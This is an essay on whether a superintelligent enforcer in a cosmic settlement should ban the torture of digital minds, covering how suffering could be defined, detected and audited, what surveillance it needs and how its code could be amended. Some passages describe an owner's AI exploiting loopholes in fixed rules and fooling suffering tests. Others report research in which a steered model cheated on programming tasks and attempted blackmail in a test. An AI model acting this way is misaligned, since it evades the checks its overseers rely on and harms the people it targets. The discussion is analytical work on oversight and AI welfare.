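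Rulers risk more by signing a treaty when somebody might enforce it. In *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, Chapman and Chaudoin (2013) studied who joined the court, which can prosecute individual leaders. Peaceful democracies were the most likely to join. Non-democracies with weak courts and a history of political violence, which had the most to fear from prosecution, tended to stay out.

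Together these results suggest that almost every country, including those that torture, would sign an unenforced ban on torture, but that many of the torturers would refuse a ban that an enforcer could reliably uphold. The results are much weaker evidence about how many others would sign because of a ban. A country that hates torture abroad gives up very little by joining a treaty with countries that practise it, and it couldn't stop them by staying out. Parties to a cosmic settlement without a ban might be guaranteeing a torturer's hold on whole galaxies forever, which could give them a much stronger reason to refuse to sign.

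### When intervention no longer means war

Much of the historical case for live and let live is that intervening gets people killed. Forcing a prince to tolerate Lutherans meant marching an army through his villages, and ending American slavery took four years of war. Governments that did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide feared losing soldiers. An enforcer that nobody can resist could free the first party's simulated people without a battle, so this reason for tolerance would mostly disappear once the enforcer was in place. It would still apply during the negotiations, when a party that rejected a ban could threaten to fight.

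Other lessons from these cases don't depend on how destructive war is. NATO's mandate in Libya grew as the campaign went on, and an enforcer that faced no resistance could expand its mandate more easily. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, the federal government used its superior force on behalf of slaveholders. An enforcer with a duty to return runaway minds to their owners would do the same far more efficiently.

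The subjects of past settlements could also resist or leave. Bohemian Protestants rebelled, Salzburgers walked to Prussia, and Americans who escaped from slavery kept it a political issue in northern towns for decades. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands more fled to the Union army, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought in it. Their resistance is part of why settlements made without their consent eventually broke down.

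A simulated prisoner can't flee to another state, as some persecuted Protestants fled to Prussia. Its owner can read a conspirator's thoughts, and can delete the rebels or reset everyone to a state before the plot began. A cosmic settlement that ignored created minds could therefore last far longer than the American bargain over slavery did, and the parties couldn't count on unrest to make them reconsider.

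## Whether forbidden suffering can be defined and detected

Under past settlements, outsiders often learned from refugees that a ruler was persecuting people. An enforcer in a galaxy full of computers would have much less evidence. To stop the first party from punishing its simulated people, the enforcer would have to know which systems can feel anything, which feelings the settlement forbids, and whether a given machine is producing any of those feelings. A mistake about any of these could lead it to overlook torture or shut down a harmless game.

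### Leaving the definition to a superintelligence

The space governance supplement to AI Futures Project's scenario says that even a superintelligent AI might need "non-trivial reflection" to find the precise bounds of torture and slavery. A reader commenting on the project's announcement complained that the two rules weren't particularly well defined.

The reader who wanted AI to work out moral philosophy before anyone signed a treaty was responding to that admission. They also objected that the scenario never explains how its AI becomes good at philosophy, as if intelligence automatically brought that ability. The author who replied thought people should mostly hand such questions to AI. Many people in the scenario would also have years of access to roughly human-level AI, which would hopefully help them make progress. But the author wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully.

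The reader is probably right that an AI able to say what any strange program feels would have solved one of the hardest problems in philosophy, but it is less clear that the rest of ethics would follow. A perfect measure of suffering wouldn't settle whether wilderness matters more than happy people, or how much pain someone may accept for a religion. The parties could agree on every fact about the first party's prisoners and still disagree about what to forbid.

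The parties would also have to draw this line before launch. If each copy of the enforcer defined torture for itself, copies in different galaxies might reach different definitions, and the most distant copies could never exchange messages to reconcile them.

### Which systems can feel

Bostrom and Shulman start from substrate independence, the thesis that any physical system can be conscious if it carries out the right computations. On this view, the enforcer should inspect software. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system. It implies that a conventional digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. The same simulated prisoner could then be in agony on one kind of chip and feel nothing on another, so the enforcer should inspect hardware. The neuroscientist Anil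 Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A party that agreed with Seth could sign a ban on torture in good faith while believing it didn't apply to its computers.

Experiments on humans have not settled the matter. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories in the group agreed on the predictions in advance, and the researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Some predictions of each theory failed, but neither side gave up its theory.

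*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, assesses AI systems without deciding which theory of consciousness is correct. It draws 14 indicators from several theories and checks AI systems for them. One indicator is a limited workspace whose contents are available to the whole system. The paper finds no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. In a 2025 follow-up, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, many of the same researchers treat the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious.

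A settlement could use a list like this, but the indicators mostly concern whether a system is conscious, not whether it can suffer. A conscious mind might see colours and hear music without anything feeling good or bad to it. An owner might also build a mind that lacks the listed features and suffers anyway.

Some parties would start from stranger premises. In an online discussion of encrypted civilisations, one participant held that nothing can suffer more than a star, because suffering is wasted energy and stars waste a lot of it. Another replied that a star's energy would do far more harm if somebody used it to simulate the Holocaust repeatedly. The first participant accepted the counterexample but still thought the basic idea was defensible. An enforcer that followed this idea would extinguish the stars and might allow torture that wasted little energy.

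### Which feelings to forbid

Existing legal definitions of torture and slavery do not fit digital minds well. The UN Convention against Torture (1984) defines torture as severe pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, for purposes such as punishment, with the involvement of a public official. It excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions, so a sole owner who writes all of a territory's laws could call any punishment a lawful sanction. The Slavery Convention (1926) is too broad, because it defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership. An owner who can copy, pause or sell a digital mind exercises several of those powers, even if the mind is happy and free to leave.

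The word "severe" is also open to wide interpretation. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that hooding, sleep deprivation, continuous loud noise and two other techniques British forces had used on detainees in Northern Ireland were inhuman and degrading, but not torture. In 2002 the US Justice Department argued in a memo that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. It withdrew the memo two years later. The lawyers in both disputes disagreed even though they were judging the suffering of human bodies like their own.

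If the parties agree on a ten-point scale of suffering and forbid anything above 8, a cruel owner can still keep a prisoner at 7.9 for a thousand years. The parties could instead limit intensity multiplied by duration, but then 90 days of boredom at 0.1 would count as much as one day at 9. Cubing the intensity first gives a more sensible result. One day at 9 then equals about a day and a half at 7.9, or roughly 2,000 years at 0.1. The choice of power would determine which lives are legal in every galaxy, but no fact of nature makes three the right power, and a party focused on preventing suffering would want a higher one.

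Consent makes the definition harder. Roko's baseline rule forbids only "unwanted" torture, but somebody could agree to a thousand years of torture with no way to back out, then change their mind on the first day. One participant in the encryption discussion thought allowing such agreements would give people too much control over their future selves. Another said that if their future self came to believe it deserved eternal torture, they would much rather someone killed it than granted its wish. The rule should therefore probably follow what the sufferer wants at the time. Even that rule fails for a mind that craves torture so badly that going without it is also agony. Such a mind can't have a tolerable life, so the only way to protect it is not to create it.

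### A clever AI against a fixed rule

Cederborg's case of Bob and Steve shows how an owner's AI could exploit whatever wording the parties choose. Bob's AI is forbidden to torture anyone, so it punishes Steve by creating a double of him that suffers from its own psychology. The AI picks a version of Steve whose worldview makes existing a moral duty, so that the double consents to exist. The real Steve doesn't share that worldview and sees only suffering in the result. Since he regards the double as himself in the relevant sense, he would be a victim by his own standards even if he never found out. The AI could make many slightly different copies and keep them alive for a very long time.

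Cederborg compares the rules to a box meant to contain an AI. Both fail if the people who design them miss even one way out that a cleverer AI can find.

This is a strong argument against a narrow list that nobody can change, but a weaker one against a ban on extreme suffering whatever its cause. Bob's AI might still find loopholes in the broader ban, but whatever it did through them would have to fall short of extreme suffering.

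Bob's AI might still try to fool the test for suffering. Machine-learning researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Someone with access to the classifier can search for changes that work. Similarly, Bob's AI could generate billions of minds and keep one that was in agony by any sensible standard but that the test scored as content. A fixed test would be easy to fool this way, and publishing it would make the search easier.

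Roko replies that the AIs checking for aggression could be as capable as Bob's. That is a good answer to this search, because the enforcer could keep looking for tests that have been fooled and repairing them. It doesn't answer Cederborg's original case, in which the enforcer applies the rules perfectly but the rules are inadequate. To handle that case, the parties would have to tell the enforcer to protect the purpose of the rules, as a judge might when a statute has an obvious gap. They would then be agreeing to its judgement as well as to the written rules, and would need to trust it with more power.

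Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would let people hide their existence from other utopias, except for a few specified tests such as whether torture is taking place. Bob's AI couldn't aim at Steve if it had never heard of him. Roko later described the block as deleting Steve from Bob's memory, but conceded that the AI might still mistreat a version of someone similar, called Eve. Cederborg, who hadn't understood the block to involve erasing memories, replied that it would have to erase conversations about Steve too, so two old friends might no longer know why they had once nearly stopped speaking. Bob's AI could still infer a good deal about Steve from his effects on other people.

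People can't all control every outcome they care about, because their wishes overlap. Cederborg's alternative is meant to avoid this contradiction by instead giving each person influence over the aims that AIs adopt about them.

Bob's AI aims to punish heretics, and Steve is only one of them. The proposal would help if the AI instead aimed to hurt Steve by name. If he gets a say over every preference that covers him by description, then almost everyone gets a say over almost every general aim, including a wish to make all people kinder. But if he gets a say only over preferences that name him, a cruel owner can describe victims without naming them. The proposal also does little for the first party's simulated people, who don't exist when the AI adopts its aims. Somebody would have to speak for them, and the settlement would have to specify what that person may refuse.

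### What an audit of computing can reveal

Even with a perfect definition, the enforcer would have to find the suffering. The easiest evidence to collect is physical. An inspector can count the chips in a territory, measure the power they draw and the heat they give off, and record what enters and leaves each building. These measurements put an upper limit on how much computation could be taking place. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are probably enough to perform the brain's tasks. A facility that performs 10<sup>24</sup> could therefore be running about a billion human-like minds in real time, or it could be forecasting the weather and contain no minds.

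To tell these apart, the inspector has to look at the program. If it has the source code and the data, it can compare them with designs it already knows. A well-documented copy of a human brain would be easy to recognise. A mind designed from scratch by an AI might resemble nothing in the enforcer's records, and an owner could write ordinary code in an obscure form to hide what the code does.

If the enforcer runs a copy of a suspicious program to see what it does, and the program is a torture simulation, the enforcer has tortured someone. It would therefore need to examine most programs without running them for long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls harm to simulated minds "mind crime" and warns that an AI might commit it by accident when it models people in detail to predict their behavior.

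### Why no test can classify every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

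The enforcer can't have a perfect test for whether a program will ever run a tortured mind. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a new program that performs the calculation first and runs a torture simulation only if the calculation stops. The new program leads to torture exactly when the calculation stops, so a perfect test could be used to determine whether any such calculation stops. Turing showed that no general method can do this. The argument doesn't depend on what suffering is, as long as at least one program produces it. It also works if suffering depends on how a program runs internally, whereas Rice's theorem concerns only what programs compute.

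For example, an owner could write a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and, if it finds one, tortures someone. To classify this program in advance, the enforcer would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, which says no such number exists, is true.

The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, but every real computer has a finite amount. In principle, an inspector could follow a finite computer until it repeated a state and began to loop, but this could take far too long, since even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10<sup>301</sup> possible states. A more practical approach is for the enforcer to let the prime-number search run, watch it, and stop it if it starts to build a mind. The enforcer would then have to recognise suffering quickly when it began, but would not have to predict it.

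The enforcer could also reverse the burden of proof and let owners run only approved kinds of program. Rice's theorem rules out a test that sorts every program correctly, but a test can still avoid approving any harmful program if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. Owners would have to write their programs in a form that is easy to check, perhaps with a mathematical proof that the programs stay within certain limits. The enforcer would reject the prime-number search because nobody needs a torture simulation attached to it.

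| Approach | What the enforcer must do | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every program in advance | Solve an impossible problem | Some programs, whatever test it uses |
| Watch programs as they run | Recognise suffering when it starts | The moments before it reacts, and minds it fails to recognise |
| Run only approved kinds | Check a proof for each kind | Many harmless programs that lack a proof |

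Approval can fail because some harmless-looking programs can run other programs. Players of *Minecraft*, a building game, have built working computers from its blocks. With enough time and memory, such a computer could run anything, including a mind. The enforcer would therefore have to limit what people do inside an approved program, or cap its size and speed. Any person who can imagine others in enough detail poses a similar problem, and few parties would agree to a settlement that required them to get approval for their thoughts.

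### Computations that nobody outside can read

Encryption could defeat an audit even if the enforcer had the program and all its data. Cryptographers know how to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, though the methods are much slower than ordinary computing. Without the key, the enforcer would see that a lot of computation was happening but not what it was about, and if the owner destroyed the key, nobody outside could ever find out.

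In the same online discussion, one participant argued that outsiders should assume the worst about a sealed civilisation, because owners could prove at least something about what happens inside and those with nothing to hide would do so. Suppose five owners cause 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of suffering, and neighbours assume that each sealed territory causes the average amount, which is 2. The owners at 0 and 1 gain by revealing the truth. The average of the remaining three is 3, so the owner at 2 reveals it as well, and then the owner at 3. Only the worst territory stays sealed. Economists call this process "unravelling".

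The argument assumes that proof requires few resources and that owners don't want privacy for its own sake. It also leaves open what the neighbours should do. The participant who proposed it would let outsiders destroy a sealed civilisation and use its computing power for something better. Another objected that this would kill the people inside, most of whom may never have chosen to live behind encryption. If the sealed territory belongs to the first party, those people are that party's prisoners.

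Other commenters suggested that the enforcer might insert an encrypted copy of itself that could see the hidden world and improve it. Some kinds of encryption would allow this because they let someone who can't read the data still add to it. The copy couldn't report back, so the enforcer would have to trust it to act well alone. The copy would also have to understand a world whose format nobody had described to it.

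It would be simpler to require owners, before a computation starts, either to give the enforcer a key to the computation or to run only programs that come with a proof of good behaviour. Some cryptographic proofs show that a hidden computation followed a rule and reveal almost nothing else. But a computer can check such a proof only if the rule is exact. A limit of a million processors would work, but a ban on torture would need a definition that a machine could apply.

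### What researchers can read inside AI systems now

Current AI systems give some idea of how hard it is to judge whether a digital mind has feelings. The simplest evidence is a system's reports about itself, but these are hard to interpret. A language model learns to write from human text, which is full of descriptions of pain, and developers then train it to describe itself in particular ways. A system that learned from us can reproduce the signs we use to detect feeling whether or not it feels anything, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem.

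Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had language models play a game for points and told them that the highest-scoring choice came with pain of a stated intensity. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was bad enough. If an animal gave up food to avoid injury, that would be good evidence that it can feel. But the models had only read a sentence about pain, and they may have been imitating people in stories, who often avoid it.

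Researchers have therefore started to examine what happens inside models. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Cameron Berg and colleagues altered a model's internal features associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed these features and less often when they strengthened them. If the model were only acting, suppressing role-play should have made such claims less frequent. But the features may also affect how readily a model repeats things that humans commonly say, so the result is hard to interpret.

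In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can notice their own internal states. Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it detected an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than an unchecked self-report, because Lindsey knew which concept was present. But an enforcer could hardly rely on self-reports with such a low detection rate.

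Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) found activity patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and calm and influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model was more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. These patterns therefore work at least partly like emotions, but the paper doesn't conclude that the model feels desperate, and nobody has an accepted way to check whether it does.

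On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, announced a shift from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to produce. Translating internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to help monitor its models. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

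The team's aim is to catch dangerous behaviour, which is easier to check than suffering. If a monitor indicates that a model plans to sabotage some code, researchers can look at the code, but if it indicates that the model is in agony, they have no independent record to compare with the translation. With better tools, an enforcer could learn exactly what a program is computing and still not know whether the program is suffering. For a close copy of a human brain, the parties might accept the copy's testimony, backed by what they know of the original. The less a mind resembles that of any human or animal, the more the judgment depends on a theory of which minds can suffer.

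### False alarms and missed cases

The enforcer will never be certain that torture is occurring, so it needs a probability threshold for acting. Let *H* be the harm of missing a case of torture, and *C* the harm of stopping something harmless. The enforcer should act when the probability of torture is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If missing a case of torture is a thousand times as bad as a needless shutdown, the threshold is about one in a thousand.

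That threshold seems very protective, but torture may be so rare that even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a galaxy runs a billion programs, and a thousand of them torture someone. A test catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The enforcer could stop every program the test flags, or run further tests with independent errors and stop only the programs that every test flags. The last column counts each missed case as 1,000 and each needless shutdown as 1.

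| Failed tests needed | Torture programs missed | Harmless programs stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection at all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| One | 10 | 10 million | About 10 million |
| Two | 20 | 100,000 | About 120,000 |
| Three | 30 | 1,000 | About 31,000 |
| Four | 39 | 10 | About 39,000 |

With a single test, the enforcer would do ten times as much harm as it would by ignoring torture. Three tests would reduce the harm to about 3 per cent of what it would be without inspection. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all relied on the same mistaken theory of consciousness. A deliberate torturer would also choose a design that passes, so the missed cases wouldn't be a random 1 per cent.

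The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the enforcer does next. If it deletes a program that was a contented mind, it has killed someone. If it instead pauses the program and saves its state, the mind may notice only that time has passed outside. A short pause does so little harm that the enforcer could use it on weak evidence and reserve irreversible actions for cases in which it is nearly certain.

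### Simpler signs to look for

The parties might prefer a rule that doesn't mention suffering, so that the enforcer has less to interpret. The most obvious candidate is a ban on negative rewards, but an owner could probably comply with it without reducing any suffering. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions, and a low score looks like a punishment. Adding the same amount to every score usually leaves the best strategy unchanged, as long as the system can't affect how long it runs. A robot that gets 0 for success and −10 for failure will learn to do the same things as one that gets 10 for success and 0 for failure. An owner could therefore add 10 to every score, and the robot would probably still feel whatever it felt before.

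A limit on certain designs would be harder to evade. The parties could, for example, ban unlicensed copies of human brains, since almost everyone who thinks digital minds can suffer would agree that these could. The enforcer could recognise such copies by their structure, without a theory of every possible mind. The rule would protect the first party's prisoners if they were close enough to human, but not the minds less like ours that a determined torturer would build instead.

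Giving programs a way to stop what is happening to them can also substitute for a test of suffering. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, after the models had shown what looked like distress in them. Anthropic was deeply uncertain whether the models had any welfare to protect, but the precaution was easy to take. A settlement could similarly require every complex program to include a stop signal that its owner can't block. Many programs would never use it, and some minds couldn't understand it or wouldn't want to use it. If a program did send the signal, the enforcer could pause it before knowing whether it contained a mind.

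## What policing adds to the enforcer's surveillance and power

An enforcer has to see inside each territory whether it looks for suffering or only guards borders. A party could build a fleet or a rival superintelligence entirely within its own share, and it might be too late to stop either one once it crossed a border. The downside of internal protection is therefore only the surveillance and power it adds to what the parties would have to accept anyway.

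### What borders alone require

Forethought expects surveillance to be "fairly extensive" even under a narrow code. The nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, send spacecraft to other star systems or disable it later, which might mean monitoring every large industrial facility. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* adds that its AI would have to prevent any training run that might produce a dangerous rival, or audit the result. That could involve close oversight of the training itself.

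The enforcer also has to guard against physics that could destroy everyone. Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists ten kinds of danger that could end a galactic civilisation, including strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, and self-replicating machines that hunt down inhabited worlds. Stone guesses that the list covers less than half of the real dangers. Stone admits that the requirements for a government that could prevent them all "basically describe God": it would need to know every route to such a catastrophe, observe any activity that might lead there and have the power to stop it.

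How intrusive this would be depends on the size of the smallest dangerous machine. Damon Binder's essay *Destroying the universe* (2026), the source of the 25 per cent estimate for vacuum decay, suggests it might be enormous. In one scenario, the trigger is a precise arrangement of Higgs bosons, the particles linked to the field that gives other particles their mass. The arrangement would contain less than a kilojoule, roughly the energy needed to lift a heavy man by a metre, so the enforcer couldn't find it by looking for huge energy use. But producing suitable Higgs bosons might require an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and Binder sees no reliable way to arrange them.

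Another possible trigger is a microscopic black hole. With existing methods, an accelerator powerful enough to make one would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Much stronger electric fields could shorten it, though Binder doubts that any realistic method would come close to the theoretical limit. An enforcer could watch for such machines without entering anyone's home.

Physicists disagree about whether an enforcer would need to guard against artificial vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 researchers for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that the vacuum can decay at all and, if it can, an 18.8 per cent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9 per cent. Answers to the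 second question were sharply split, with 11 respondents answering zero and five answering 90 per cent or more. Some of those who answered zero argued that the hot early universe would already have triggered the decay. Twenty volunteers can't settle the question, but even 9 per cent is high enough to justify inspecting giant accelerators.

Self-replicating machines could be a harder problem, because the first one might be small. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers technologies that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, such as biology tools that a person with basic training could use to kill millions. He describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck while AI watched for danger. Forethought says its own audits resemble this, but hopes that only large-scale industry will need watching. If that hope is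 wrong, an enforcer that policed only boundaries would already be watching everyone, and enforcing a ban on torture as well would take away little more privacy.

### From factories to single minds

If only large machines are dangerous to outsiders, a ban on torture adds much more.

| What the enforcer watches | For borders alone | For a ban on torture as well |
|---|---|---|
| Launch sites and spacecraft | All that could reach another star | No change |
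| Weapons, factories and accelerators | Those large enough to threaten outsiders | No change |
| New superintelligences | Whether they could overpower the enforcer | Also whether they suffer |
| Tampering with the enforcer | Attempts to disable it | Also attempts to hide minds from it |
| Ordinary computers | Those that could run a rival, alone or linked together | Any that could run one mind |

Suppose a rival superintelligence needs at least 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, and a human-like mind needs 10<sup>15</sup>, which is Carlsmith's figure. An enforcer worried only about rivals could ignore any isolated computer below the first figure, even though it could hold almost a million prisoners. To protect every mind, the enforcer would have to inspect computers a million times less powerful, and a territory could contain a million times as many of them.

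Policing would also require the enforcer to collect more personal information. Assessing a rival requires knowing what the system can do and is trying to do, while finding suffering requires knowing what a mind feels. In a territory whose citizens are themselves digital, inspecting every computation would include reading every citizen's thoughts. A digital monk might accept inspections of the power plant but object strongly to having his prayers inspected.

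A ban on mass torture would need far less inspection than a ban that protects every individual. Suppose a territory has a trillion small computers and its owner uses one in a million of them to torture somebody. If the enforcer inspects five million computers at random, the chance that it finds at least one victim is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>5,000,000</sup>, or about 99.3 per cent, and it leaves 99.9995 per cent of the computers uninspected. If there is only one victim, the enforcer would have to inspect 99 per cent of the computers for a 99 per cent chance of finding that victim. The calculation assumes that inspecting a computer reveals any torture on it and that the owner can't move victims to avoid inspection.

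Forethought's threshold of astronomical suffering would leave many victims unprotected, but it would also preserve a great deal of privacy. The parties could protect some isolated victims without searching every computer by combining random inspections with the stop signal that lets a mind call for help itself. This would not protect victims who can't or won't use the signal.

Forethought also suggests that some rules need less reliable enforcement than others. A little evasion of galactic taxes would not destroy the universe, but surveillance for vacuum decay has to be "incredibly robust". A ban on torture falls between these cases. Each missed victim would be a terrible failure but would not doom everyone else, so the parties could reasonably decide to leave some private computing unmonitored.

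### More reasons to use the same force

A ban on torture gives the enforcer no new weapons, because the enforcer already has to be the strongest force in every colony. If it stopped obeying its instructions, it could impose a religion or torture people itself, whether its mandate covered only boundaries or also banned torture.

The breadth of the enforcer's mandate matters if the enforcer mostly obeys it. A broader mandate gives it more occasions to use force and more words to interpret, and gives whoever later takes control of the enforcer better information. Forethought points out that surveillance built to stop terrorists can also find political dissidents, and would not trust any current government with the nightwatchman's powers. A record of what every mind fears would be much more useful to a tyrant than records of factories and launches.

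Forethought suggests "structured transparency" as a remedy, in which an inspector learns the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests dividing the work among several systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. In a cosmic settlement, the system that looks for suffering could be unarmed and report only which computer to pause. The armed system would then never see anyone's private life, although the parties would have to make sure the systems couldn't collude.

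Somebody also has to settle unclear cases. The same proposal would let the AI simulate a panel of people and follow their agreement, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. Neither method suits a ban on torture, because the simulated panel might consist of digital minds that never consented to take part, and the bargain would give no weight to a powerless prisoner.

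Internal protection could also make the borders easier to guard. Stone thinks the likeliest motive for destroying a galaxy is a wish to end astronomical suffering in it. If the enforcer shielded the first party's prisoners from rescue, somebody elsewhere might conclude that vacuum decay was the only way to help them, and the enforcer would have to watch sympathisers as well as torturers. Stone mentions a "back door" that would permit such a catastrophe if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering. The back door would be extremely dangerous, because anyone who could fake evidence of the suffering could use it. An effective ban on astronomical suffering would remove this motive for destroying a galaxy without creating a back door.

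### A flaw in every copy

To protect against a bug shared by every nightwatchman, Forethought proposes building several designs that enforce the same policy. Whether this helps depends on which rule the bug affects. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and ten designs each guard a tenth of the territories.

| Outcome | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
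| Some territories could trigger vacuum decay | 1 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| The torture ban fails in some territories | 1 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| The torture ban fails in every territory | 1 per cent | One in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Expected share of territories without a working ban | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

Vacuum decay that starts in one unguarded territory may destroy most of the others, so using ten enforcer designs is nearly ten times as dangerous as using one. With torture, using ten designs makes it more likely that protection fails somewhere but almost impossible that it fails everywhere. The same is true of a flaw that makes the enforcer attack the people it is supposed to protect, as long as each copy can be confined to its own territory. The parties might therefore use one heavily tested design for the physical dangers and several for internal protection.

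Real flaws wouldn't be fully independent. If one AI wrote all ten designs, it might repeat its mistakes. Using different designs also doesn't protect against an error in the policy they share. If the code defines suffering as limited to biological brains, ten perfect enforcers will all ignore the first party's prisoners.

### Who may change the code

A fixed code preserves its drafters' errors. If the great powers had fixed one in 1700, it would almost certainly have permitted slavery. Forethought says it is glad that no past government could lock in its laws indefinitely. It defends the nightwatchman as close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives include filling the universe with hedonium or letting a very wise AI make every important decision. That defence is stronger for the rules on borders than for a ban on suffering, which would lock in a contested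 theory of which minds can feel.

But if people can amend the code, somebody can capture the process. Stone argues that any event with a constant chance of happening, however small, becomes almost certain given enough time. If the chance of capture stayed at one in a million per century, it would add up to only 0.01 per cent over 10,000 years, but capture would be almost certain over ten billion years. Better safeguards might lower the rate over time, but a single capture could be permanent if the captors then abolished amendments.

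Requiring unanimity protects every party from new prohibitions, but among ten billion parties it would in practice prevent any change. If one in a million refused a typical amendment, about 10,000 parties would veto it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would require a consensus of the major powers to change its AI's duties or retire it. It would avoid naming those powers, because the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years. Somebody would therefore have to decide who counts as a major power, and a party could try to qualify by accumulating resources.

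A supermajority rule prevents a handful of parties from blocking a correction that nearly everyone wants. It doesn't protect an unpopular minority, and a faction that can create voters could reach the threshold by itself. A faction with one billion of the ten billion votes would need 17 billion new loyal voters to control two-thirds of the total, and 80 billion to control 90 per cent. With a galaxy full of computers, it could create 80 billion almost as easily as 17 billion. Requiring new minds to share their creator's vote would solve this problem, but the minds most in need of a ban on torture would then have no independent say in keeping it.

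If a rule has an expiry date, a deadlock over renewing it ends the rule instead of keeping it in place. This works well for doubtful rules that a later generation might be glad to lose, such as a limit on harsh religious discipline, but badly for a ban on torture. If renewal required a unanimous vote, one torturer could end the ban, and if it required two-thirds, a little over a third of the voters could.

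| How the code can change | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| It can't | Nobody can capture it | Every original error is permanent |
| By unanimous vote | No party faces a new ban against its will | One party can block any correction |
| By supermajority | A few parties can't block a correction | A large or manufactured majority can oppress the rest |
| Rules expire unless renewed | Bad rules lapse | Opponents of a good rule only have to wait |

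All of these procedures work better before the probes leave. Messages cross the inhabited solar system in hours, but a proposal sent to Andromeda would get no answer for about five million years. Distant copies would also have to accept instructions they couldn't easily check. The update system is a weakness shared by all the copies, however different their designs, because anyone who stole the authority to issue updates could rewrite every copy within range.

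Forethought doubts that updates about physical dangers will be needed, because people should know most of what is physically possible before they expand. Stone's guess that more than half of the dangers are still unknown is a reason to wait for that knowledge. Waiting may help less with the rules on suffering, since better physics wouldn't reveal which programs can feel. To give themselves time to find errors in those rules, the parties could let a large supermajority amend them during a trial period of thousands of years inside the solar system, and then close them to amendment. They would still risk making an error permanent.

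### When the enforcer switches off

The enforcer could instead be set to expire once the expansion of the universe has put the galaxies beyond one another's reach. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* estimates that the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours) will be isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. The last stars may shine for about 100 trillion years, so surveillance would last for only about 0.15 per cent of that time. Forethought thinks that the great majority of lives might come after the separation, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under a nightwatchman.

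Some civilisations would still be in danger by then. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* proposes a "Planck Collider Treaty" to stop civilisations from building accelerators that could create domain walls, which are boundaries between regions with different physics. In the long run, the treaty would matter only within the Local Group, because cosmic expansion will protect everyone else. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so its star systems will never lose contact. If the enforcers there switched off, a reckless civilisation in one system could still destroy billions of others. The parties would have to accept that risk or keep some enforcers running.

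The enforcer would have to keep enforcing a ban on torture in every share even after the shares had separated, because a torturer could otherwise wait until it switched off and then start.

If the enforcer stayed on to uphold the ban on torture, it could stop a torturer only by remaining the strongest force in the galaxy. It would therefore still have to monitor weapons, factories and new superintelligences, even where none of them could hurt anyone outside. A ban that lasted until the last stars went out would make all this surveillance last about 700 times as long. The extra time may add more surveillance than the inspections for torture do. Such a long ban would also give a hidden flaw, or a slow change in the enforcer's aims, far more time to cause harm.

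### Whether anyone can guarantee a narrow remit

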